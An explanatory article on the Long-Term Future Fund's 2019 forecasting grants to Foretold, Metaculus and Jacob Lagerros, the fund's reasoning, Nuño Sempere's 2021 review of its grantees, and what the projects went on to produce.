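# The Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 forecasting grants and what became of them

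## The three grants and the fund's reasons for making them

The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and spends them on work meant to improve humanity's long-term future, much of it research on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. It is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to give their time and money where they do the most good. In 2019, five volunteers, most with other full-time jobs, chose the fund's grants. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main charities, had to approve each one.

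That spring the fund put $167,000 into forecasting. Ozzie Gooen, a software developer, received $70,000 for Foretold, a new forecasting website. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, received $70,000 for Metaculus, an existing forecasting website he had co-founded. Jacob Lagerros received $27,000 for a service that would connect AI safety researchers with skilled forecasters. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's five managers, wrote up all three grants, including both his reasons and his doubts.

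### How the April 2019 round worked

The fund received close to 100 applications over about a month, plus a two-week extension after an unexpected donation of about $715,000. Habryka explained the selection process in the comments under the forum post where the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) first announced its recommendations. Managers and advisers scored each application from −5 to +5 in a shared spreadsheet, abstaining where they had a conflict of interest. The managers then met by video to discuss every application that at least one of them liked, spoke to some applicants, contacted references and revised their scores. Nearly every grant they recommended had two fairly strong supporters and a total score above 3.

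Some managers disliked the result, and Habryka shared the worry that adding up scores favoured applications that everybody found vaguely good but nobody was excited about. Late in the review, they tried another method. Each manager proposed grants for 15% of the budget, which would go through unless a colleague vetoed them, and for another 45%, which the group added together and funded until the money ran out. With five managers, up to 75% of the budget could in principle go to grants chosen by individual managers. That suits hits-based giving, which means funding many risky projects in the expectation that a few large successes will make up for the failures. The new method produced almost the same list as the old one, with one grant added and one dropped, and the fund used the new list.

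The board was short of time throughout the round. Habryka estimated that it spent about 80 hours on the work, and that an applicant nobody knew would need another five to ten hours of interviews and reference checks. He gave this as a common reason for rejecting plans that looked good, and said that referrals from trusted people mattered a good deal. Several commenters objected that this favoured people already in the managers' network. Habryka's familiarity with the forecasting grantees varied. He had often talked with Gooen in person, did not know Aguirre well, and relied on other funders' judgement of Lagerros.

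The managers recommended 23 grants worth $923,150. Private donors paid for two that the Centre for Effective Altruism did not fund. The final write-up, the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), lists the other 21, worth $875,150. About 19% of that money went to forecasting. The only grant in the round larger than Gooen's and Aguirre's was $150,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning.

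### What a forecasting platform does

A forecasting platform is a website where many people give probabilities for future events and receive a score once the outcome is clear. Suppose Ana gives a bill an 80% chance of becoming law by December, Ben gives it 60% and Carla 40%, and it does become law by then. A common scoring rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Ana scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, Ben 0.16 and Carla 0.36.

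Under this rule, someone who believes the true chance is p but reports q can expect a penalty of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting what they actually think.

Pooling also helps. The average of the three forecasts is 60%, which scores 0.16, while the three individual scores average about 0.19. Under this rule, the averaged forecast never scores worse than the forecasters do on average. Ana did better than the pool here, but nobody could have known beforehand that she would.

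Judging a forecaster's skill takes many questions. With enough of them, a site can measure calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For a well-calibrated forecaster, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should occur. Someone can be well calibrated by quoting the long-run average every time, so the scores also reward confident forecasts that turn out right. A superforecaster is a person whose forecasts have been unusually accurate over many scored questions.

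### Foretold

The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018) records an earlier grant to Gooen of $20,000 for an online community of forecasters, researchers and data scientists who would predict things that matter to effective altruists. His sample questions included how many Google searches there would be for "reinforcement learning" in 2020, and how many people the careers charity 80,000 Hours would cause to change their plans that year. Organisations could then use the predictions to set priorities. The fund's managers cited their conversations with him and his earlier work on Guesstimate, a spreadsheet in which every cell holds a probability distribution. The money covered basic set-up and first tests.

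Less than four months later he asked for more. He wrote that the first grant had given him the security to be more ambitious, but that engineers were expensive and he wanted to be able to promise a new hire some stability. He expected to spend most of the money on programming. The fund granted the full $70,000 he requested, which according to Habryka was to pay for one software engineer.

The main product was Foretold, a forecasting application that handles full probability distributions. For the Google question, a user can spread 100% over all the possible answers, with, say, an even chance on a figure between 10 and 20 million and a 5% chance on anything above 50 million. This shows how unsure the forecaster is, which a single best guess does not. Gooen had begun testing Foretold with users, who were asking for more features. He thought the hard part would be handling 1,000 or more live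 questions at a time, which would require new work on both the interface and the system behind it. He also described a side project, Ken, to help organisations keep structured data in what amounted to private versions of Wikidata, the open database of facts that supports Wikipedia. He had started to connect a Ken software library to Foretold.

Members of several organisations had told Gooen that they would use Foretold once it had a particular set of features, and that no existing system met their needs. This is weak evidence of demand, because people can say they would use a product that does not exist yet without committing to anything. Gooen said he would measure progress in the short term by user activity, upvotes on the discussion site LessWrong and feedback from EA researchers. Later he hoped to set up evaluation procedures for many projects, including his own.

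Habryka thought Guesstimate was innovative and very well executed, and he rated Gooen's judgement in this field highly. His main worry was attracting users. PredictionBook, an earlier forecasting site built by the team of Matt Fallshaw, who chaired the fund during this round, had struggled to get people to use it. Guesstimate also had few users and little interest from industry. Habryka concluded that one should not underestimate how hard it is to make a product good enough that people use it. But by his own account Guesstimate was well made and still attracted few users, so quality cannot have been the whole problem, and hiring an engineer mainly improves quality.

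He replied that many attempts would fail before anyone built a good platform, so a few sites without users should not deter a funder. He also pointed out that the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting effort that grew out of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, did have a steady crowd of forecasters. He valued Gooen's habit of publishing his thinking too, because other people could build on the writing even if Foretold found no users.

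A commenter on the Long-Term Future Fund's forum post asked how Foretold differed from Mosaic, a tool from the AI nonprofit Ought, which received $50,000 in the same round. Gooen, who had worked at Ought for a few months and helped make Mosaic, replied that Mosaic breaks large problems into tiny pieces of text, whereas Foretold has people put probabilities on future events and separately share information about their thinking.

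The same commenter asked why the fund did not take a stake in the business. Habryka was unsure whether the fund could legally own one, and did not want Gooen to commit to a for-profit company so early. Gooen said he had no plan to make money from the work, which he was doing as part of his research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He had once hoped that Guesstimate could be a business that also served effective altruists, but found that the versions likely to sell were specialised tools, such as ones for real estate, with little use for EA causes. Building a company first could take 6 to 20 years, and he was planning on a horizon of 10 to 30. Without paying customers, Foretold would depend on grants and lack the clearest sign that people valued it.

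### Metaculus

When Aguirre applied, Metaculus already had about 10,000 registered users, who had made more than 120,000 predictions on more than 1,000 questions. In the short term, he wanted to serve communities that already cared about forecasts, especially effective altruists, and to help people train as forecasters. In the longer term, he hoped to improve decisions by supplying well-calibrated numbers, and eventually to encourage a wider culture of holding people accountable for their predictions.

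He proposed two expansions. One would add social features: private messages, notifications, private groups, incentives for sharing information, and a way to follow other forecasters so that small teams could form around a question.

The other would link the questions into a network. Users would state how one question bore on another. A link could be as simple as a request for an alert when a related probability changed, or it could be a logical rule such as "Y happens only if X happens". Under that rule, if forecasters give X a 50% chance and think that Y has a 40% chance if X occurs, Y has a 20% chance overall. If news lifts X to 80%, Y should rise to 32%, and a linked system could make that change without anyone revisiting the question about Y. Aguirre ultimately wanted the crowd to build a model of this kind, through which new information would spread.

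Habryka was already impressed by Metaculus. He wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's write-up that the site had improved people's ability to forecast important events and let them practise and demonstrate their skill. Its team had been quick to help organisations working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects), and at the time was helping Lagerros and a colleague, Ben Goldhaber, set up a private version for questions about AI.

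He was troubled that nobody worked on Metaculus full time. He argued that projects like this tend to go much better with a champion who can devote themselves fully to the work, which Aguirre did not seem able to do. He expected the site to struggle without such a person, though he admitted that he had not investigated thoroughly. He also saw Metaculus as a competitor of the Good Judgment Project, which had far more money and staff. The Good Judgment Project's ability to attract forecasters had reassured him about Foretold, but it counted against Metaculus because it might draw forecasters away.

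Aguirre had asked for $150,000. The fund gave a little under half, and a major motive was to let Metaculus hire a champion, ideally one who could also program or design interfaces. The managers hoped for this hire but did not require it, since their only condition was that grantees spend the money on the project they had applied for. Gooen had requested the same amount for a single engineer, so the grant could hardly cover a new leader and both expansions. Habryka said he could imagine strongly recommending the full amount if a competent champion appeared. The fund made Metaculus a further grant in 2020.

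This forecasting grant drew the most criticism. One commenter on the forum post asked why the fund was giving money to small companies instead of investing in them. Another replied that only Metaculus was a company, and that setting up the legal means to invest would not be worthwhile for one case a year. Another complaint was that the three forecasting projects might duplicate one another. The applications do describe different things (new software, a public site with an existing crowd, and a service for a small group of researchers), but Lagerros was working with both of the other projects, so trouble at one could have hurt the rest.

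In a longer comment, one commenter tried to quantify the difference the fund had made, and judged that neither individual donors nor larger funders would have found 20 of the 23 recommended grants. A stricter count of 16 left out four grants that other commenters had questioned, including Metaculus. Both counts rest on presumption, and both include Lagerros, whom two other funders had already found and paid.

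### The Lagerros project

Lagerros proposed a private platform where AI safety and policy researchers could put questions directly to a pool of "superforecaster-equivalents". Researchers have little time, and estimating a probability well can take hours of reading. Aspiring effective altruists with excellent calibration and more free time could do that work instead, which would also give them something useful to do.

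He already had a half-time salary from EA Grants, a Centre for Effective Altruism programme, and money for direct expenses from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). Since then he had left a master's course to work on the project full time, because he thought that was the only way to build something great, and had run into logistical problems with other funders. The $27,000 was for food, board and travel over about the next 12 months, with enough slack to take risks and pursue unexpected opportunities.

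Habryka favoured the work for much the same reasons as he favoured Foretold and Metaculus. He also noted that Lagerros had been part of the community for about three years, had competently co-directed a conference in Oxford in 2016 and had written thoughtful essays on LessWrong. The Future of Humanity Institute's Research Scholars Programme and BERI had both backed the project, and Habryka liked the people Lagerros was working with. He wrote in the fund's write-up that he "did not assess the grant in detail", since those two organisations had already looked into it more closely and the application had arisen only from the difficulties with other funders.

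That was a sensible way to save time on a small grant, but it means the public case rests on other people's assessments, whose contents Habryka did not report. He recorded no doubts about the project, but he had examined it so little that this should not be taken as confidence. He also did not mention the obvious worry that busy researchers might not bother to write questions and then act on the answers.

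### The argument behind all three

Habryka had no time to set out his general view of forecasting platforms and referred readers to his notes on Gooen. There he argued that people who want to improve the long-term future are confused about what counts as progress and which problems most need solving. To make headway, many of them have to work together and keep a record of what they have learned. He thought better online platforms would help them do so, and that there were still easy improvements to make. In his application, Gooen argued that with a powerful forecasting system, effective altruists would predict better, see more clearly what matters, agree more easily on hard questions, and so choose better projects.

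The best-supported part of Habryka's argument is the claim that forecasting platforms can be accurate. He cited Tetlock's work as showing that a simple platform can outperform government bodies such as the CIA, and older work by the economist Robin Hanson on prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a probability. He mentioned each briefly and gave no figures, but both are real bodies of research. He supported the claim that easy improvements were available with his own judgement and the example of Guesstimate. He already believed in such improvements before he considered these applications, and had chosen to work on online forums for that reason.

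His evidence on whether people would use the platforms was mixed, but leaned towards their not using them. PredictionBook and Guesstimate were evidence against, the Good Judgment Project was evidence for, and Metaculus, with 10,000 accounts, was somewhere in between.

The remaining steps in the argument had little support. Nobody named a decision that a forecast had changed. Habryka came closest when he said that Metaculus had helped organisations get answers to important questions, but an accurate answer doesn't necessarily change a decision. There was no evidence that better decisions would lead to a better long-term future. Such evidence would be hard to get, because a platform can score a forecast only once the outcome is known. Questions about the distant future, which the fund cared about most, take the longest to resolve, so a forecaster's skill at them has to be judged by their record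 on next year's events.

These uncertainties don't make the grants unreasonable. A funder that expects most of its grants to fail can accept a plan with many uncertain steps if the sums are modest and the possible gain is large. But that makes it very important to find out afterwards whether anyone used the platforms and whether the forecasts changed any decisions.

A commenter on the Long-Term Future Fund's post asked whether the fund planned to follow up on its grants and what success would look like for each. Habryka replied that he would like to follow up, but that doing it properly needed continuous contact with grantees, which the managers didn't have the capacity for. They might one day hire someone half-time to do it. For now, he expected to review a grant when the same person applied for another, and he thought he would do this better when a real decision depended on it. He expected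 many grantees to reapply, but under this plan a project that closed or found money elsewhere would get no review from the fund. He did not say what success would look like, which left Gooen's own list of measures as the most definite standard for any of the three grants. The board was also about to shrink, since Fallshaw stepped down that summer and Matt Wage took over as chair, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019).

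## How the 2021 review graded the fund's grantees

In June 2021 Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher outside the fund, published the follow-up that Habryka had not had time to do. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, he graded grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. Those rounds included two grants to Gooen, who had suggested the review, and one each to Metaculus and Lagerros. Sempere judged nearly half of the grants he examined to be successful and could find very little about another quarter. He published only two of the individual grades, neither of them for a forecasting project.

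### How Sempere graded a grant

Sempere picked these two rounds because the grantees had had at least two years to produce something, and because the fund's managers had by then begun to explain their choices in detail. He did not have the applications, so he started from the fund's published description of each grant and its reasons for making it. He then briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum (effective altruism's main discussion site) and wrote down what he found and his assessment of it. Finally, he put each grant into one of five categories, four ranging from "more successful than expected" to "not successful" and a fifth for grants he could find very little about.

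Sempere consulted few other people. Contacting everyone would have taken much longer, and he and Gooen also wanted to know how much an outsider could find out without contacting people. He said he was aiming for 80% of the value of an evaluation in 20% of the time.

The category names don't make clear whose expectations Sempere meant, and a commenter on the review asked him. He admitted that this was tricky. Ideally he would have measured the good each grant did per dollar, but he thought this impractical because the grants were in such different fields. Instead, he judged each grant by whether it achieved the purpose in the fund's rationale or, if the plan had changed, something similarly valuable.

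The test sensibly allows for a change of plan, because a project can drop its original product and still use the money well. But the test can't sort grants into five categories by itself. A grantee who does exactly what the fund paid for passes, and whether that is "as expected" or "more than expected" depends on how likely it looked beforehand. Habryka had given no odds for the forecasting grants. A reader asked the managers about this in *Do the LTFF fund managers make forecasts about potential outcomes of grants?*, noting that the funder Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell had begun making such forecasts by 2016. Without forecasts from the fund, Sempere had to reconstruct the expectations himself, when he already knew the outcomes of many of the projects.

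One of Sempere's two public grades was for a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles to make videos about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. At the time of the grant, Miles's YouTube videos averaged about 20,000 views. The nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000, or about 960,000 in all. Sempere assumed one such grant a year and put the cost at about 7 cents a view. Miles also received about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, so the views were not all due to the grant, but Sempere thought even 30 cents a view would be cheap. He wrote that it mattered more whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which he could not tell. He still graded the grant "more successful than expected".

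A former manager of the fund later came to a similar view. *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* includes Miles in a short list of grantees that stood out as "great". The list also includes two forecasting projects, the prediction market site Manifold Markets and the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament. None of the three forecasting projects from 2019 appear, but this means little because the list only gives examples.

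The other public grade was for Vyacheslav Matyuhin's $50,000 grant for Kocherga, a Moscow meeting place for effective altruists and rationalists (people who try to improve their own reasoning). Sempere did write to Matyuhin, who told him that the grant had kept Kocherga running until 2020, when it began to cover its own costs. Matyuhin also said that Kocherga had since moved online and was getting 100 to 120 registrations a week. Sempere thought the case for Kocherga's impact was about as good as it had been three years earlier, and graded the grant "as successful as expected".

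Both grades are based on activity, measured by views for Miles and by survival and attendance for Kocherga. By the same standard, a forecasting website with a growing number of users would get a good grade even if nobody acted on its forecasts.

### The results

| Outcome | Funding | Share of funding | Grants | Share of grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | $178,500 | 22% | 6 | 26% |
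| As successful as expected | $147,250 | 18% | 5 | 22% |
| Not as successful as hoped for | $80,000 | 10% | 3 | 13% |
| Not successful | $110,000 | 14% | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | $287,900 | 36% | 6 | 26% |
| Total | $803,650 | 100% | 23 | 100% |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40%, which is hard to reproduce from the table. The top two categories hold 11 grants, which is 48% of the 23 in the table, or 65% of the 17 he could judge. He may have included another five grants that he left out of the table, since 11 of 28 is 39%. He may instead have measured success by share of funding. The successful grants received $325,750, which is 41% of the funding in the table, or 33% if the five excluded grants are added. He did not show his calculation, so both explanations are guesses.

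The figure is 48% if the six grants with very little information are all counted as failures, and 65% if they are assumed to have gone about as well as the rest. Sempere at first leaned towards taking the lack of information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he learned that several had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to assess.

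In a separate thread about publishing evaluations, forum member Aaron Gertler told Sempere that an evaluator who finds nothing should report the outcome as unclear, because a grantee whose book never appeared may have fallen ill or taken a better job. Sempere replied that finding nothing is still evidence, since successful projects are more likely to leave a trace. Suppose 60% of grants succeed, and a search finds something for 80% of the successes but only 30% of the failures. Out of 100 grants, the search would find nothing for 12 successes and 28 failures, so a grant for which it found nothing would have a 30% chance of having succeeded. On these made-up figures, about two of the six grants for which Sempere found nothing would be successes, and the success rate for all 23 would be about 57%. Gertler accepted the logic, but distinguished what to believe about a person from what to publish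 about them. He said he would be more comfortable drawing a negative conclusion about a whole round if nothing could be found for most of its grantees.

The six grants on which Sempere found very little information averaged about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the 17 he could judge, so the missing information covers a larger share of the money than of the grants. April's largest grant was $150,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality. If Sempere counted it in full, he either found very little about it or excluded it, because it doesn't fit in any of the four rows with a verdict. Three of those rows total less than $150,000, and the top row has only $139,500 left after Miles's $39,000.

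Eight days after the review, in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), Sempere also estimated that the review contained two significant mistakes and half a dozen minor ones "out of 24 grants", although the table has 23. If both significant mistakes misclassified a grant as a success or a failure, the true number of successes could be anything from 9 to 13, or 39% to 57% of the 23.

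Sempere drew few general lessons. Grantees with experience of the work they had applied to do seemed to have done significantly better. Grants for conferences and workshops generally delivered. Individual researchers mostly did well, and those who didn't seemed to have had vaguer plans, though he admitted he might be calling the plans vague because they had failed. A commenter who was involved in the project and had read the grades found few surprises in them, and thought regular readers of the two forums could guess most of them from what they already knew of the grantees. The pattern about experience would favour Gooen, who had built Guesstimate, and Aguirre, who already had a working site, but it is only a tendency among a couple of dozen grants and doesn't establish either grantee's grade.

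### What Sempere left out

Sempere shared a private, grant-by-grant version with some of the fund's managers, and some of them told him it was at least somewhat useful. He did not publish it because people might find a public grade unfair, stressful or intrusive. He assumed that most of the grantees who failed had taken reasonable risks in good faith, and a bad review might lead others to treat them poorly. His judgements were also speculative, and a mistake could do disproportionate harm to the grantee.

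Sempere considered everything from publishing all the grades to publishing only the table, and chose the table plus two examples as the least risky option. He asked forum readers whether this struck the right balance. Miles was a fairly public figure whose numbers anyone could check, and Sempere asked Matyuhin for permission. This was considerate, but it means that both public examples are successes, and readers never see what he took to be a failure. One commenter said that this made the success rate hard to interpret, and asked how other funders would have scored.

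Another person worried that public reviews would discourage people from applying for grants. The fund had already heard a similar complaint about its own write-ups. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) includes its first anonymous grant, to a doctoral student who did not want a personal public report.

Sempere thought it was more acceptable to criticise organisations publicly, and he was blunt about them in the later evaluations. He sorted the researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk by how well their work fitted his priorities, and classed about 14 as unaligned or unproductive and about 5 as aligned. Commenters called this "almost unfairly subjective". He could have graded Metaculus publicly on the same principle, but he did not.

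Five grants worth $195,000 are missing from the table because Sempere perceived a conflict of interest. He also avoided grading people who had given him personal information without knowing that he might one day evaluate them. Sempere had ties to Gooen. In November 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund had granted Sempere $41,337 for a year of independent research, part of it with the Oxford researcher Phil Trammell on when philanthropists should spend their money, and part with Gooen on forecasting at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), the nonprofit through which Gooen was continuing his work. By the time of the review, Sempere was also leading Metaforecast, a QURI project to build a search tool for forecasts from many websites, with Gooen's support.

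Gooen's grants of $20,000 and $70,000 were therefore probably among the five. That would leave $105,000 for the other three, which fits several combinations. If Metaculus was one of them, the remaining two came to $35,000; if Lagerros was, they came to $78,000. If both were, the last grant was $8,000, far below the April average of about $42,000, so Sempere probably graded at least one of the two projects. He also had a connection to Metaculus, which let Metaforecast use its forecasts and supplied more than half of the tool's active questions. But a $70,000 grant would also fit into more than one row of the table. The published figures don't show whether Sempere graded Metaculus or, if he did, what grade he gave.

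Leaving out these grants guards against favouritism towards colleagues, but not against any reluctance to criticise a fund that had recently paid Sempere. He did not mention his own grant in the review, although the fund had announced it publicly. The results show little sign of such reluctance, as he graded six projects as disappointing and was open about how much he did not know. The executive director of EA Funds, the body that ran the fund, welcomed the review. Someone writing from the funders' side then suggested paying $2,000 for any future evaluation that forum readers rated highly enough, whatever its findings, so that reviewers would not feel pressure to please the funders.

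### What a success rate can show

A funder that practises hits-based giving expects most of its projects to fail, so a high success rate could mean that it is taking too little risk. Sempere found a success rate of 30 to 40% intuitively disappointing, but thought it might reflect the right amount of risk. One commenter, however, thought the results looked so positive that the fund might not be taking enough risk.

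A simple example shows why that is possible. Suppose a safe project always produces 1 unit of value, while a risky one has a 10% chance of producing 50 units and otherwise produces none. Ten safe projects produce 10 units in total with a 100% success rate, while ten risky ones produce 50 on average with a 10% success rate. A funder with only these options should choose the risky projects, even though most will fail.

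Failures aren't necessarily good news. Ten of these risky projects have a 35% chance of producing nothing, which would make them look the same as ten hopeless ones. Sempere replied that a low success rate is encouraging only if every project is a jackpot, a dud or a sure thing, and sure things are worth much less than the average of jackpots and duds. He doubted that most projects were like that. His example was GovAI, an AI governance research group whose results he expected to range from modest to very large. Repeated failures would make him less hopeful about such a group, and a few successes would make him more hopeful.

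The commenter then explained that managers who favour projects that look typical or fairly safe may miss the rare ones that produce most of the value. In theory, such managers could do worse than a lottery among all the applicants, though the commenter thought this implausible for the fund. The commenter also conceded that the first reaction had probably been a mistake, because the share of grants that beat expectations doesn't straightforwardly show whether managers are missing the best projects. That seems right, since the grades compare each project with what people expected of it. A cautious funder and a bold one could therefore get the same results.

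Another commenter read the results as a sign of good calibration. Without the six silent grants, six did better than expected, five did as expected and six did worse, so the managers seem to have known roughly what to expect. But Sempere had no stated probabilities to check against the results, so they can't show calibration in the strict sense. An even split would at most show that expectations were not consistently too high or too low, and 12 surprises are too few to show even that with much confidence. If each surprise had a 60% chance of being good, six or fewer of the 12 would still be good about a third of the time. If all six silent grants were failures, bad surprises would outnumber good ones by two to one.

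The table also doesn't show how much value each grant produced. Suppose the fund expects 1 unit of value from a small workshop and gets 2, and expects 100 units from an ambitious research project and gets 60. The workshop is "more successful than expected" and the research is "not as successful as hoped for", even though the research produced 30 times as much value. One commenter noted that a single grant could account for 99% of the value of all 23, and that it could even be one of the disappointing ones, though this was not the most likely case. Another wanted an extra category for projects that did far better than expected, since a hits-based funder mainly needs to know whether it has any. Sempere agreed that he needed more categories, and said that ignoring total value was among the things he liked least about the review.

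## What Foretold and the Lagerros project produced

Gooen opened Foretold to the public about seven months after the grant, but few people seem to have used it, and by 2026 it no longer worked. Lagerros and his partner, Ben Goldhaber, ran a private platform for forecasting AI and then published tools for writing better questions, but their venture was no longer visibly active by about 2020. The two projects collaborated on a 2019 experiment on Foretold, in which a small crowd tried to predict what a researcher would conclude.

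### How Foretold worked

In *Introducing Foretold.io*, published on 16 October 2019, Gooen (2019) invited effective altruists and LessWrong readers to try a test version of Foretold, which he called a prediction registry. He thanked the fund and its donors, whose money had let him hire contractors for much of the engineering and design. He reported having spent about $25,000 of the $90,000 he had raised from the fund across his two grants.

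Foretold accepted probability curves of any shape, while most forecasting tools at the time took a single probability or a fairly simple curve. A user could type "5 to 20", as in Guesstimate, or combine several curves into one with two peaks. A two-peaked curve would suit a question about next year's budget for an agency that the government may or may not abolish.

In its main experiment, the Foretold team combined forecasts with a plain average and scored them by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The team's published figures fit base 2, in which a forecast of 100% scores 0, 50% scores −1 and 6% scores about −4. For a forecast of a quantity, the score depends on how much probability the forecast put near the answer.

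This rule heavily penalizes people who are confident and wrong. Averaging a group's forecasts limits how much its most overconfident members lower its score. Suppose Ana gave 80% to the range containing the answer and Ben gave it 0.1%. Ana scores −0.3 and Ben −10, an average of about −5. But the average of their two forecasts gives the range 40%, which scores −1.3.

Gooen likened Metaculus to a single well-honed workflow for one long list of questions. He said he had designed Foretold for trying out different ways of forecasting. Groups could create their own public or private communities, and programmers could connect bots that made forecasts and received scores. Members of a community could see each other's predictions, which Metaculus hid. The code was open, so anyone could run a separate copy. Gooen admitted that splitting users into communities made it harder to direct forecasters to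 one central set of valuable questions.

Several effective altruist organisations already made forecasts internally, but almost all of them used Google Docs, and Gooen thought the main obstacle was the lack of an easy private system. At launch, he listed four kinds of use: personal questions, internal predictions at the Future of Humanity Institute, a tournament on the results of the annual survey of effective altruists, and a few small experiments. He gave no user numbers. The institute employed him, so its use of Foretold is weak evidence of the outside demand he had described in his application. In April 2020, he made a notebook to generate tables of Foretold questions for Ought, which is a later sign of use. This record fits Habryka's warning that finding users would be the hard part.

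### Lagerros's platform and Parallel Forecast

Lagerros had a working platform before the fund paid him. In *Inviting EA forecasters to AI forecasting platform*, posted on 30 January 2019, Lagerros wrote that he and Goldhaber had a live site meant to help AI safety and policy organisations make decisions. Its users included superforecasters and researchers from OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley. The pair awarded regular prizes of $400 and $200 for the best comments and held online workshops where users worked on their forecasts together. The site was presumably the private version of Metaculus that Habryka mentioned, which the pair later called Metaculus AI.

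The service ran in some form, and researchers joined it. It is much less clear whether it worked as Lagerros had proposed, with researchers asking questions and others making forecasts, because he did not say which users did which. Neither he nor Goldhaber seems to have published an example of a researcher who requested a forecast and then acted on it.

During 2019 the two turned to the problem of writing good forecasting questions. A question must be precise to be scored, but precise questions often miss the point. For example, the answer to "Will an AI lab have been nationalized by 2024?" would technically be yes if the US government rescued General Motors in a financial crisis, because the carmaker has a self-driving research division. A forecaster would then have to think about the car industry instead of AI policy.

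They released three tools through their venture, Parallel Forecast. The first was a dictionary of AI terms for use in forecasting questions. It defines a job as automatable, for example, if a machine can outperform the median worker at no more than 10,000 times the cost. The dictionary had numbered versions so that forecasters could tell which definition applied. Lagerros and Goldhaber made it with users of Metaculus AI, with funding from BERI. David Manheim, another forecasting researcher, later took over its development.

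They also recruited a council of AI researchers to settle questions that no public record could answer. Suppose someone predicted in 2000 that by 2020 a program could teach itself to play the board game Othello better than any human. The technology probably existed by 2020, but nobody had built the program. The council could rule on whether somebody could have built it. The series page, *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, lists as the last of the three a free database of 76 questions about AI progress, with detailed rules for deciding each answer.

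Lagerros and Goldhaber thought AI forecasting would need these tools because it would need so many questions. They guessed that the research group AI Impacts had written about 140 articles out of perhaps 1,400 it would need. If each article contained between 1 and 30 uncertain claims, forecasters would have between 1,400 and 42,000 claims to estimate. The Good Judgment Project had answered about 500 questions in four years.

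The argument is reasonable, but it points to a difficulty with Lagerros's original plan, which promised researchers forecasts "with minimal overhead". If a single good question can take many hours to write, someone who understands the researcher's problem has to write it, and often that will be the researcher.

Parallel Forecast did not last long. Gooen set up QURI in 2019 to support both his own work and Parallel's. An early QURI website lists 2018 as Parallel's start and describes its separate budget as "currently inactive". The site's timeline ends in 2020, so the work had probably stopped by then or soon after. Lagerros and Goldhaber remained on QURI's board.

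### Predicting a researcher's conclusions

In December 2019, Lagerros and his collaborators, including Gooen, reported their largest experiment in two posts. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* explains the reasoning, and *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes the method and results. The fund and BERI both paid for the experiment.

The aim was to extend the judgment of one trusted researcher, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, to more claims than she could check herself. She was known for judging a book's reliability by checking a sample of its claims. Suppose a funder has 100 claims to check and she has time for ten. If forecasters predict her verdict on all 100 without knowing which ten she will examine, they have a reason to try hard on every one, and the funder gets an estimate of what she would have said about the other 90. The team called this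 amplification, after a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano for aligning AI systems.

Van Nostrand chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. One was that Britain's legal climate before industrialisation favoured industry more than continental Europe's did. She spent three minutes on each claim and drew a curve from 0 to 100% showing how confident she expected to be in it after ten more hours of research. Nineteen forecasters the team recruited through effective altruism events and other forecasting sites then predicted the curve she would draw after she had worked for about 45 minutes. They earned a base fee and a bonus for beating the crowd's average.

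She then picked eight of the ten claims at random and spent six hours on them. The team gave her the forecasters' sources and factual notes but removed their opinions and probabilities. When she later saw the removed material, she changed none of her answers. She also researched two of the claims for another three hours each and judged the rest again from her notes a week later. The team found her judgments highly consistent.

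The crowd's average forecast scored about −0.5, roughly the score for giving a 70% chance to an event that happens. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates scored about −4, as if she had given such an event a 5% chance. The team later ran a modified version with online crowdworkers, who also scored about −4 but were at a disadvantage because they didn't know whose judgement they were predicting.

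That is a big gap, but it rests on eight claims, and the two groups' 95% confidence intervals overlapped for 80 to 90% of the experiment. Van Nostrand's first estimates were also easy to improve on, because she had made them quickly and the scoring rule penalizes narrow guesses. The team found that most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each question, and suspected that these helped mainly by adding uncertainty. If so, widening her curves might have achieved some of the same gain without any forecasters.

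The team also estimated that a crowd forecast cost 1.2 times as much as asking Van Nostrand directly, counting the participants' time but not the organisers'. It measured value by how far the crowd had moved from her first estimate towards the average of her final curve, which it treated as the truth. The crowd delivered about 73% as much value per unit of cost as she did. This implies that it supplied about 88% as much information as she did (0.73 × 1.2) for 20% more money, so paying her would have been better for these eight claims. The crowdworkers' answers were worse than her first guesses, so their value was negative.

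The team called the result a tentative "existence proof", meaning evidence that a crowd can do this at all. They had not set out to show that the method was cheap, and hoped to improve the ratio later. Forecasters can work in parallel on far more claims than one person could check. A smaller crowd might do nearly as well, but two average forecasters might not be enough, because the first forecaster on most questions was also one of the best. Gooen pointed out that Van Nostrand's time was fairly cheap and that the method might be more useful with a more expensive expert.

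In two earlier trials, which used about a tenth of the forecasting effort, forecasters had predicted her judgements poorly. The team disclosed this and made all the data public. One success in three attempts on small samples is weak evidence that the method would work again.

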